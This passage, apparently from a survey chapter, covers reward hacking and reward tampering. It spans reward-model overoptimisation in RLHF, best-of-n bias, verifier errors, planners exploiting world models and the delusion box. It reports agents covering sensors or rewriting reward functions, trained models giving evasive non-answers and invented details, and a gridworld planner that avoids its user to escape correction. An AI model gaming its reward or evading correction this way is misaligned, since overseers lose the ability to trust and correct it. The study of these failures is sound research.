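Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, scaled this method up to Atari games and simulated robots. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks one. The reward model gives clip $i$ a total score $\hat r_i$, and its predicted probability that the person picks clip 1 is

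$$\frac{e^{\hat r_1}}{e^{\hat r_1}+e^{\hat r_2}}$$

If one clip scores 1 point higher than the other, the predicted probability that it is chosen is 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, the probability is 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a language model, the comparison is between two responses to the same prompt instead of two clips.

The reward model is trained only on pairs that people judged, so its score for behaviour unlike anything in those pairs is an extrapolation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, even though extra words add nothing beyond some length. Testing the model on held-out comparisons won't expose this error,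 because they come from the same kind of behaviour as the training data.

Training a policy on these scores changes the outputs that the reward model has to score. The policy samples outputs, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more probable, including the overrated ones. The next batch contains more overrated outputs, and perhaps some more extreme variants. Underrated outputs become rarer, so the two kinds of error don't cancel out. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that the policy can move towards a region where the reward model is unreliable.

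### Frozen and retrained reward models

If a frozen reward model scores an output wrongly, it repeats the same error every time that output appears, like a corrupt state in a CRMDP. More samples from the policy can't correct the error, but new human judgements can.

Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training. To test whether this was necessary, they trained some reward models only on comparisons from the beginning of training. In Pong, these models sometimes captured only part of the task, so agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

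Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran a more direct test. In most of their experiments, a program that knew the game score made the comparisons, so they could measure true reward. They took the reward model from a successful run, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model was still being trained, although a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* it did much worse, and the reward predicted by the model rose sharply while the game score plummeted.

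If annotators keep giving feedback, they can mark down an exploit once it becomes common in the agent's play. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen, though they also saw temporary drops in performance during online training, especially with noisy labels. Their agents learned by a form of Q-learning and the Pong agents by policy gradients, so reward hacking isn't limited to one update rule.

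Retraining helps only if the new judgements are better than the old scores. Some human annotators in the Atari study tried to encourage exploration, and their feedback produced "reward pits" that trapped agents in repetitive behaviour. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a reward model keeps learning from the observed reward. Unless its training data is checked, such a model would learn the bonus for hacking. Freezing the reward model worked where it had already learned the true reward and failed elsewhere.

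For language models, this kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated several rounds of it, retraining the reward model between rounds. Exploitation decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some exploitation remained. Retraining therefore helped, as it had in the Atari experiments, but did not match their near-complete success.

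### Why the best-scoring sample is overrated

Reward model scores can mislead even if the policy never changes. Suppose a model writes $n$ equally good answers, and a reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. Best-of-$n$ selection then picks the answer with the highest score. The table gives the average error in the selected answer's score, in standard deviations of the error.

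| Answers to choose from | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Selecting the highest-scoring answer introduces bias even though no individual score is biased, because an answer with a large positive error is more likely to win. Scoring the winner again with the same model doesn't remove the bias, because the model returns the same score. A planner that searches over predicted futures selects in the same way.

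In this example the selection does no harm, because all the answers are equally good. If the answers also differ in true quality, part of the winner's higher score comes from better quality. Gao and colleagues show that when quality and error are independent and normal, this share equals the variance of the quality divided by the combined variance. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has a score 3.55 above average and a true quality 1.77 above average. Choosing from more answers therefore still improves the result, but true quality rises only half as much as the score.

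Noise of this kind inflates scores but never makes true reward fall. True reward falls only if the errors behave differently among the highest scores, as they would if the policy had moved beyond the reward model's training data.

### The maximum in Q-learning

Q-learning has an upward bias of its own, even when every reward is correct. Its target contains $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the highest of several imperfect estimates. If ten actions are equally valuable and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 1.54 on average. The update copies this overestimate to the preceding state and, from there, to earlier ones.

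Double Q-learning keeps two sets of value estimates, using one to choose an action and the other to evaluate it. If the first set overrates an action by chance, the second is no more likely to overrate it as a result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives an example with standard normal errors, in which Q-learning's bias grows with the number of actions while double Q-learning has none. However, *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) notes that the method can lead to slight underestimates, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN, the common neural-network version, as only a partial fix.

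Maximisation bias disappears as a tabular learner's estimates converge, provided it keeps sampling every action in every state, but a reward model's errors remain because the estimates converge to values that include them. Double estimators don't remove these errors. In the sensor example, both sets of estimates would give covering the sensor a value of 5. The Atari agents that exploited frozen reward models were using double Q-learning.

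### Overoptimisation curves

By 2022, researchers had many anecdotes about reward hacking but few measurements of how it grows. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four environments with misspecified rewards and varied the agents' capabilities through network size, action precision, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned more of the misspecified reward but less true reward. In some cases true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, so tests on weaker agents would have given little warning.

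Gao and colleagues measured the same divergence for learned reward models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and validate proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ selection or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score.

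They measured how far the policy had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the log of how much more probable each output has become. For best-of-$n$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

or about 1.4 for $n=10$, 3.6 for $n=100$ and 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and gold scores measured from the starting policy's average, these formulas fitted the curves:

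$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both formulas, the gold score rises, peaks and falls. Under best-of-$n$, it peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, it would peak at about 150 samples. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

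Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then found that it held up to $n=60{,}000$, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after seeing all the data. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs outside the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, and more data raised gold scores. The reward models were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

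Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for a similar change in reward, so KL is a poor way to compare the two. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This fits poorly with Pan and colleagues' finding about capability. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and a larger language model doesn't necessarily search harder for high scores. The gold standard is also a reward model, so the experiment can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxies.

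*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these curves well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, which Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-$n$. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact formula.

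### Does true reward still fall?

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama models against reward models from the same two families, with two larger reward models as the gold standard. They measured the share of the proxy gain that the gold score didn't support:

$$1-\frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}}$$

By the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the pairing. But the gold score levelled off, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a penalty for departing from the starting policy, and the score did fall further in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty.

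The plateau in the average hid a serious failure on ordinary factual questions. Policies trained against the Llama reward model stopped answering most of them and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. The share left unanswered rose from 10% before reinforcement learning to 67% for the Qwen policies, and from 21% to 98% for the Llama policies, whose correct answers fell from 35% to 2%.

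The Qwen reward model had a different flaw. It scored confident, made-up answers above admissions of uncertainty. When researchers asked about studies, laws and towns that didn't exist, policies trained against it made up details 97% to 100% of the time. The starting models already did so 83% and 95% of the time, so training accounts for only part of this.

Both reward models also overrated answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion, scoring them about the same as other answers when the gold standard scored them much lower. Yet such answers did not become more common. This fits the experiments with planted loopholes, where an exploit spread only if it earned more reward than what the policy was already doing.

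In other recent experiments, true reward clearly falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains models using scores for how well their answers meet a list of criteria. On medical questions, the gold score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training reward kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal-reasoning model's accuracy dropped by 43 percentage points. Of 320 test questions, 141 went from right to wrong and four went from wrong to right, while the answers became longer and used more citations and legal jargon.

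A more accurate judge reduces reward hacking but does not prevent it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges, one that agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of decisions and one that agreed on 92%. With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. With the stronger judge, models still gained some credit throughout training that the panel rejected.

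The gap between observed and true reward still widens in current models. The later fall in true reward is less consistent and depends on how far training goes, how the reward model errs, and whether the test includes the questions on which the policy got worse.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but couldn't find a simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained Qwen3 reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and for each reward model they found the highest gold score across all $n$ up to 8,192. This peak rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. $\log M$ fitted almost as well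 as $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the smallest reward model, but less well for the larger ones.

Their explanation uses the same mathematics as the selection effect. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses and contains no information about the rest. If true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

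where $K$ is the permitted KL and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, then, a larger change in the policy brings no further gain unless there are more judgements to guide it. The experiments covered best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled responses, but no trained policy.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) disputes the square-root relation between reward and KL. It proves that the best achievable gain is $\lambda$, the strength of the KL penalty, times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL in both directions. The two results agree when the reward is normally distributed, because the gain is then $\sigma^2/\lambda$ and the KL is $\sigma^2/2\lambda^2$, which makes the gain $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. With other distributions, the square-root relation can fail.

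### Errors in the tail

Best-of-$n$ depends almost entirely on the reward model's highest scores. With 64 samples, the selected answer has a 47% chance of coming from the top 1% of the score distribution. A reward model can rank ordinary answers well and still misjudge the answers it scores highest.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that the winner's true reward can fall as $n$ grows only if, in some part of the score range, higher-scoring answers are worse on average. Whether this happens depends on the distribution of the errors. The table assumes that true reward has an upper and a lower limit. The first three rows also assume that the errors are independent of true reward.

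| Error in the score | True reward of the winner as $n$ grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Approaches the maximum |
| Laplace, with larger errors more common than in the normal case | Levels off above the average |
| Heavy-tailed, with extreme errors fairly common | Returns to the average, after any initial rise |
| Normal, but most variable for bad answers | Can end below the average |

In the heavy-tailed case, an extreme score is more likely to reflect an extreme error than an excellent answer. The last row shows that optimisation can also fail without heavy tails. In one simulation of this kind, best-of-$n$ did worse than picking at random, and a reward model could fail while ranking 83% of pairs correctly.

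*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough estimate of when the decline sets in. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers are both normal, with right answers scoring higher on average but wrong ones more spread out. The wrong answers catch up at about

$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations for correct ($c$) and wrong ($w$) answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, $n^\star$ is about 260. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it is about 3,000. A small error in measuring the spread could therefore make a harmful number of samples look safe.

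Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare with real reward models, and all of them occurred in code generation. This is encouraging, but the public data they used had only 32 responses per prompt, and they point out that a curve still rising at the last measured sample size may not keep rising at larger ones. In a separate test with 256 answers per problem, one reward model failed when it was given maths answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at $n=4$ and then fell by six percentage points.

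Reinforcement learning can in principle do worse when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that some policies can then obtain arbitrarily high observed reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even under a KL penalty. For example, raising an output's probability from one in a million to 1% adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. If the reward model overrates that output by 1,000 standard deviations, the average observed reward rises by about 10 standard deviations. With light-tailed errors, an error that large would be far rarer than one output in a million.

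But the theorem is about which policies exist, and a model-free learner can reinforce an output only after sampling it. A run of 76,800 answers would have about a 7% chance of containing this one. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also appeared to have light-tailed errors. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), best-of-$n$ avoids the severe version of the problem for a broad class of reward distributions, because its reward can grow only slowly with $n$. The true reward of the answer it selects may still fall back to the average, as in the third row of the table.

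### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should reduce the overrating. Averaging four models with independent errors halves the standard deviation of the error, so the highest-scoring of 100 equally good answers would be overrated by 1.25 instead of 2.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models reduce the overrating only to 2.0, and no number of models reduces it below 1.8.

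*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that an ensemble's average score can still be too high if one member greatly overrates an output. It also tries two more cautious rules, taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty from the average when members disagree. Taking the lowest score avoids overrating an output as long as at least one member doesn't overrate it.

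In practice, shared errors limit how much an ensemble of reward models helps. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles outperformed single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. Some exploits still worked because every member made the same mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement between members was only weakly related to their error.

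The reward models in the 2026 Qwen and Llama experiments suggest this limit still applies, though Wang and colleagues didn't test them as an ensemble. One overrated invented details and the other overrated evasive answers, so combining them cautiously might have caught both errors. Neither penalised answers that repeated a user's mistake, so combining them would probably not have helped with that error.

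### Programs that check answers

For maths and code, replacing the reward model with a verifier removes the learned extrapolation, but the verifier can still make systematic errors. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests this on tasks where executable rules give the exact true reward for each output, including for the reasons behind a decision. It compares training on that reward with training on seven verifiers, each with a fault in one stage. Training on one overly lenient verifier reduced the models' true reward in every replication run, significantly in most, and the models exploited a second lenient verifier even more.

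Replacing the learned reward model with a program doesn't make such errors easier to find from inside training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what the learner observes is in general not enough to detect which accepted answers are wrong, or to guarantee that training will reduce those errors without also losing correct answers. The reason is similar to the one behind the no-free-lunch theorem, where two different true rewards produced identical observations. To correct the errors, Moya and colleagues had to add audits that report whether some of the answers are correct.

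## How planning exploits a reward differently

A model-free learner can reinforce an exploit only after a sampled episode has contained it. A planner compares courses of action inside a model before taking them, so it can choose an exploit it has never tried. It can also pursue a reward that its model predicts but the real environment doesn't give. Whether it does either depends largely on how it scores the futures it predicts.

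### Three ways to score a predicted future

Some planners predict the observed rewards that each course of action would bring, add them up and choose the course with the highest total. Others predict only states and score them with a learned reward model. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the planner also predicts states, but it scores them with the reward function in force when it plans.

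Suppose the machine with the sensor is back at the start, with many episodes of work behind it but no experience of covering the sensor. Its model has learned from other events, such as passing shadows, that the reading depends on what is in front of the sensor. If the model gives covering a probability $q$ of producing a reading of 5, a planner that predicts the reward signal values Approach at $5q$. When $q$ is above 20%, this value is more than 1, and the machine covers the sensor in its next episode. The $\epsilon$-greedy learner described earlier had to find the exploit by random exploration, which almost never finds long sequences, but a planner with a good model can find them if it searches enough.

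When a planner uses a learned reward model, its choice depends on how the network scores a covered sensor, a case absent from its training data. If people judged the finished work, and the network's input includes evidence of that work, the score may correctly be 0. If the network relies on the sensor's reading, the score may be above 1, and the machine covers the sensor. The planner picks the future with the highest of many scores, so it favours futures that the network overrates, just as best-of-$n$ selection favours overrated answers.

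The result of current-reward-function optimisation depends on what the reward function takes as input. Covering the sensor changes the readings but not the reward function. We can separate tampering with the readings from tampering with the function by adding an action at the sensor called Rewrite, which changes the reward function so that it returns 5 for any reading. The table gives the score of each future if the planner predicts its consequences correctly. Work scores 1 throughout.

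| How the planner scores a future | Sensor covered | Reward function rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward signal | 5 | 5 |
| Learned reward model | Depends on extrapolation | Depends on extrapolation |
| Current reward function, applied to predicted readings | 5 | 0 |
| Current reward function, applied to the predicted state of the work | 0 | 0 |

Using the present function removes the reason to rewrite it. The machine still covers the sensor, though, unless the function scores the work itself.

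### Rewards that exist only in the model

The planner's prediction can also be wrong. Suppose covering the sensor does nothing, but the model gives it an even chance of producing a 5. The planner values Approach at 2.5 and goes to the sensor. If the initial estimate counts as one success in two tries, each failure lowers the estimated chance, to 1/3, then 1/4, then 1/5. The third failure lowers the value of Approach to 1, equal to Work, and a fourth would lower it further. By then the machine has used three or four episodes to pursue a reward it had never received. A tabular model-free learner makes this mistake only if its designers set the initial estimates too high.

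Real experience corrects the overestimate because the planner acts on it and doesn't get the predicted reward. An underestimate can last indefinitely. If the model predicts 0.5 for a job worth 3, the planner never does the job, so it never collects the data that would raise the estimate. Experience also doesn't help if nobody updates the model. It isn't enough when a learned reward model supplies the score, because acting reveals what happened but not how people would have judged it. If covering the sensor really does produce a reading of 5, experience confirms the model's prediction of the observed reward, and nothing in the planner's data reveals the missing true reward.

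*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, lists the exploitation of model errors among the standard limitations of model-based methods. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the problem an exact definition. Let $J_p(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true transition probabilities $p$, and $J_{\hat p}(\pi)$ its expected return under the learned ones. The learned model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

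$$J_p(\pi) > J_p(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat p}(\pi') > J_{\hat p}(\pi)$$

The model then ranks the two policies in the wrong order. If the agent may choose any policy, including those that change over time, such a pair always exists unless the model's ranking of all policies matches the real-world ranking exactly, or one of the two rankings treats all policies as equal.

The definition follows one that Skalse and others proposed in 2022 for reward hacking, which compares two reward functions instead of two transition models. The paper proves that every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking, but not every case of reward hacking can be turned into model exploitation. If rewards depend only on the agent's actions, an agent can exploit a wrong reward function even though no error about transitions would change the value of any policy. Model errors are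 harder to avoid in one respect, because with a finite set of policies there is nearly always an imperfect reward function that doesn't reverse the ranking of any two policies, and no such guarantee exists for imperfect transition models.

These results show only that reversed pairs exist. A reversed pair does no harm if the planner's search never reaches it, and even if the search does, the loss may be tiny. The paper also derives a safe planning horizon, within which a relaxed version of the condition cannot occur.

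Longer plans are riskier because each predicted state feeds into the next prediction. An error of 0.01 that grows by 20% a step is 0.06 after ten steps and 0.38 after 20. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) separates two sources of the resulting error in predicted reward:

$$|\hat r - r| \;\le\; L\,\lVert \hat z - z\rVert + \varepsilon_R$$

Here $\hat z$ is the predicted state, $z$ is the real one, $L$ limits how sharply the reward model's score can change between nearby states, and $\varepsilon_R$ is the reward model's own error. Even a reward model that scores every real state correctly can give a wrong score at the end of a long imagined sequence, because the predicted state it scores differs from the real one.

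The size of a model's errors, however, poorly predicts how much they harm planning. In an example from *Dual-Frontier* (2026), a planner chooses between opening actions that lead to a goal with different probabilities. With a goal worth 1 and an error parameter of 0.1, the model predicts that one action is 0.05 better than another when it is really 0.05 worse, so the planner picks the wrong one. A third action beats the first by 0.5 in every plausible version of the world, so the same model is reliable for that comparison. The paper also describes a model that is wrong about a part of the world that doesn't affect reward, so the error changes no policy's value.

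Experiments also suggest that a model's measured accuracy can be a poor guide to the reward it leads to. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compared learned models on a task with lidar input. In one comparison, one model's mean squared prediction error was 8.15 times the other's, yet planning with either earned statistically indistinguishable rewards. The pattern held for four planning methods and for a policy trained inside the models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which errors did matter, but the usual measure of accuracy missed them. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the correlation between a model's fit to the data and the reward it led to was as low as 0.07. Deliberate changes to a model could halve the return without worsening its fit.

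Training a planner inside a fixed model gives it more chances to find such errors. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a network trained this way to improve plans and acknowledges that the network can exploit the model's mistakes. Further fine-tuning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

None of these studies gives a planner and a model-free agent the same flawed reward, and apparently no other published experiment does. The closest is Gao and colleagues' comparison of best-of-$n$ selection with reinforcement learning against the same reward models. Best-of-$n$ chooses among complete candidates, as a planner does, and its results looked fairly similar to those of reinforcement learning when plotted by proxy score. But the candidates were real outputs instead of predictions, so prediction errors could not affect the results. The claim that planners find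 exploits sooner is therefore based on how the algorithms work, not on a measured difference.

### The delusion box

A planner with a flawless model can still have a reason to tamper with its inputs. Ring and Orseau argued this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) for idealised agents based on AIXI, a planner that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and that no real computer could run. They gave each agent a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's inputs. With every action, the agent supplies a short program that the box uses to alter the next observation. A reinforcement-learning agent's observation includes its reward, a number between 0 and 1, so the agent can program the box to set it to 1 at every step.

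Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to there being a delusion box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if there is one and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, even if the attempt earns nothing in a world without one. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if a world without a box pays the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

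$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is 67% if honest behaviour earns an average reward of 0.5, and 91% if it earns 0.9. An agent that already does well therefore has to be more certain, but enough exploration can make it certain enough. Ring and Orseau assume this exploration has taken place. Their argument covers what a planner does once it believes in the box, but doesn't address how long a practical system would take to discover one.

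Replacing the reward with a goal doesn't help if the agent uses its observations to judge whether it has reached the goal, because it can program the box to show that it has. An agent that scores points for correct predictions uses the box to make its inputs predictable. Of the four kinds of agent in the paper, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. But an agent that seeks knowledge is an awkward model for a machine built to do a particular job.

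The box needs to alter only the reward, so the reinforcement-learning agent still sees everything else accurately and can still plan. Ring and Orseau also consider a simplified case in which the environment can overwrite the agent's code. The optimal agent then behaves exactly like one whose sole aim is to keep its code intact, because losing its code is the only remaining threat to its reward.

Leike and colleagues included a small delusion box in their gridworlds. The agent is meant to water tomato plants by walking over them, but it can alter its observations so that every plant looks watered. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models the effect of such a box as a state-dependent function that maps an inner reward to the observed one, much like the corruption function of a CRMDP.

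### Scoring the state of the model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that designers could avoid the problem by defining the agent's aim in terms of a model of its environment instead of its observations. The agent first learns this model from its actions and observations, and a utility function then scores the model's states in place of a reward. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their condition in this mental model.

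In one of his two worked examples, the agent can observe a true-or-false variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its guess from the previous step matches the variable. By observing the variable, it can be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. It can also overwrite its own observations, but then it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. A planner that foresees this does not overwrite them.

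If the planner scores the predicted state of the work, covering the sensor likewise adds nothing to the score and may deprive the planner of useful information. Hibbard says this doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau, whose argument concerns utilities computed from observations.

His demonstration consists of two examples rather than a general proof, and it relies on the agent needing fresh observations. An agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer needs them, so it would have no reason to avoid the box or to use it. Designers must also describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, and a specification such as "John Smith is healthy" might match the wrong part of that model or nothing at all. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, adds that the model has to be accurate, since someone who mistakes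 a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself trying to dry his hair.

Everitt and colleagues develop the proposal into belief-based rewards, which a reward function computes from the agent's internal summary of the world. The function must decode that summary correctly. Suppose the pair (0.9, 0.1) means that the agent is 90% sure of state 1. If further training reverses the order of the two numbers, an unchanged reward function will reward the opposite behaviour. A planner could also seek out internal states that the function decodes incorrectly. The sensor is no longer the weak point, but designers need a reliable way to interpret a learned model.

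### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, considered a different danger, that a program able to rewrite all of its own code could also rewrite its measure of success. His machine changes its code only after proving, under its current utility function, that the change yields more utility than leaving the code as it is. It would therefore use the current function, not the new one, to judge a switch to a function that gave everything the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of tampering with the reward function.

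Schmidhuber's usual utility function, though, is the expected sum of future reward inputs. A delusion box raises those inputs without changing the machine's code, and Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would still use it. This is the case in the first table where the agent scores predicted readings with its present function.

Hibbard proved a related result for agents that can replace their own policy, including the utility function within it. Such an agent never replaces its policy if it discounts the future at a constant rate, the environment can neither read nor write its program, and it changes only for a strict improvement. The proof is by contradiction. A replacement could do better by the present utility function only if it chose a better action at some point, but the original policy already chooses the best available action by that function. The result doesn't require a model-based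 utility function, so by itself it doesn't rule out an agent using the delusion box.

In Everitt and colleagues' version, $R_k$ is the reward function in force at step $k$, when the agent makes its plan. An ordinary planner maximises the first of these sums and a current-reward-function planner the second:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{T} R_t(s_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{T} R_k(s_t)$$

Tampering can change every later reward function $R_t$, but it is too late to change $R_k$, which the agent is already using to plan at step $k$. At the next step the agent plans with $R_{k+1}$, so if the reward function has changed, the agent's behaviour changes too. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that plan for such changes from agents that ignore them.

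### Rocks and diamonds

Their grid world of rocks and diamonds shows the difference. Its reward function wrongly pays for rocks until the agent visits the user's square.

An agent that plans for changes to its reward function works backwards from the last step. At each step it calculates what it would do under each possible reward function, but it scores every outcome with its present one. It can predict that after a correction it would stop collecting rocks and might push some out of the goal area to make room for diamonds. That would be a loss under its present function, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would in general try to preserve their goals, and this planner behaves as he expected.

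An agent that ignores changes to its reward function plans as if its present function will determine all its future actions. The correction doesn't affect how it scores its plans, so it doesn't detour around the user's square. It receives the correction on its way and then collects diamonds.

| Agent | User and parameter squares | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises observed reward | Sets both parameters to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
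| Uses the current function and plans for changes | Avoids them all | Rocks |
| Uses the current function and ignores changes | Passes the user, leaves the parameters alone | Diamonds |
| Learns the intended function | Visits the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

The agent that ignores changes succeeds partly because of the layout. It has no reason to avoid the correction or seek it out, and if the user stood in a far corner, it would probably go on collecting rocks. The last agent in the table does seek the correction, because it treats the intended reward function as unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might go too far, such as by forcefully interrogating the user. It could also ignore a valid correction if its designers gave it a wrong account of how feedback relates to what the user wants.

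Another proposed agent works out what the reward function would have become if the agent had followed some safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It then optimises that hypothetical function, which in this example rewards diamonds. Tampering with the real reward function doesn't change the hypothetical one, but working out the hypothetical one may take a lot of computation, and the agent may disregard a real update that would not have happened under the safe policy.

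The claims about the two agents that use the current function assume that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world, and that rewards depend on the state and not on which reward function is in force. If other agents could inspect the reward function, for example, a planner might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. For agents that plan for changes, the reward function must also reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise such an agent might tamper with it just to learn from the user's reaction.

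Everitt and colleagues' results concern only tampering. If a reward function is wrong and nobody corrects it, either planner pursues the wrong thing. A boat-racing planner whose current reward function rewards hitting targets would still circle in the lagoon.

### A model-free version with separate values

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested a version of current-reward-function optimisation that doesn't need a model, although the method seems to require one because the agent has to score predicted states. In their grid world, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, words lying in the world set the rules. The words initially reward diamonds, as the user wants, but the agent can push one of them so that rocks are rewarded instead, and there are more rocks than diamonds.

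A standard agent quickly learned to move the word and collect rocks. The other agent learned two value functions, one for the number of diamonds in the goal area and one for the number of rocks, and followed whichever one the current words specified. It didn't tamper, and it was much better at collecting diamonds than the standard agent, although its observed reward was lower.

The method works because moving the word puts no diamonds in the goal area, so it adds nothing to the value function for diamonds. An ordinary value function merges everything into one number, so it can't make this distinction. However, the designers had to list the relevant objects in advance, count them correctly and let the agent query the reward function. In the sensor example, the count of finished jobs would come from the sensor, so covering the sensor would inflate it. Everitt and colleagues expected most model-based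 algorithms to be fairly easy to convert and model-free ones to be harder.

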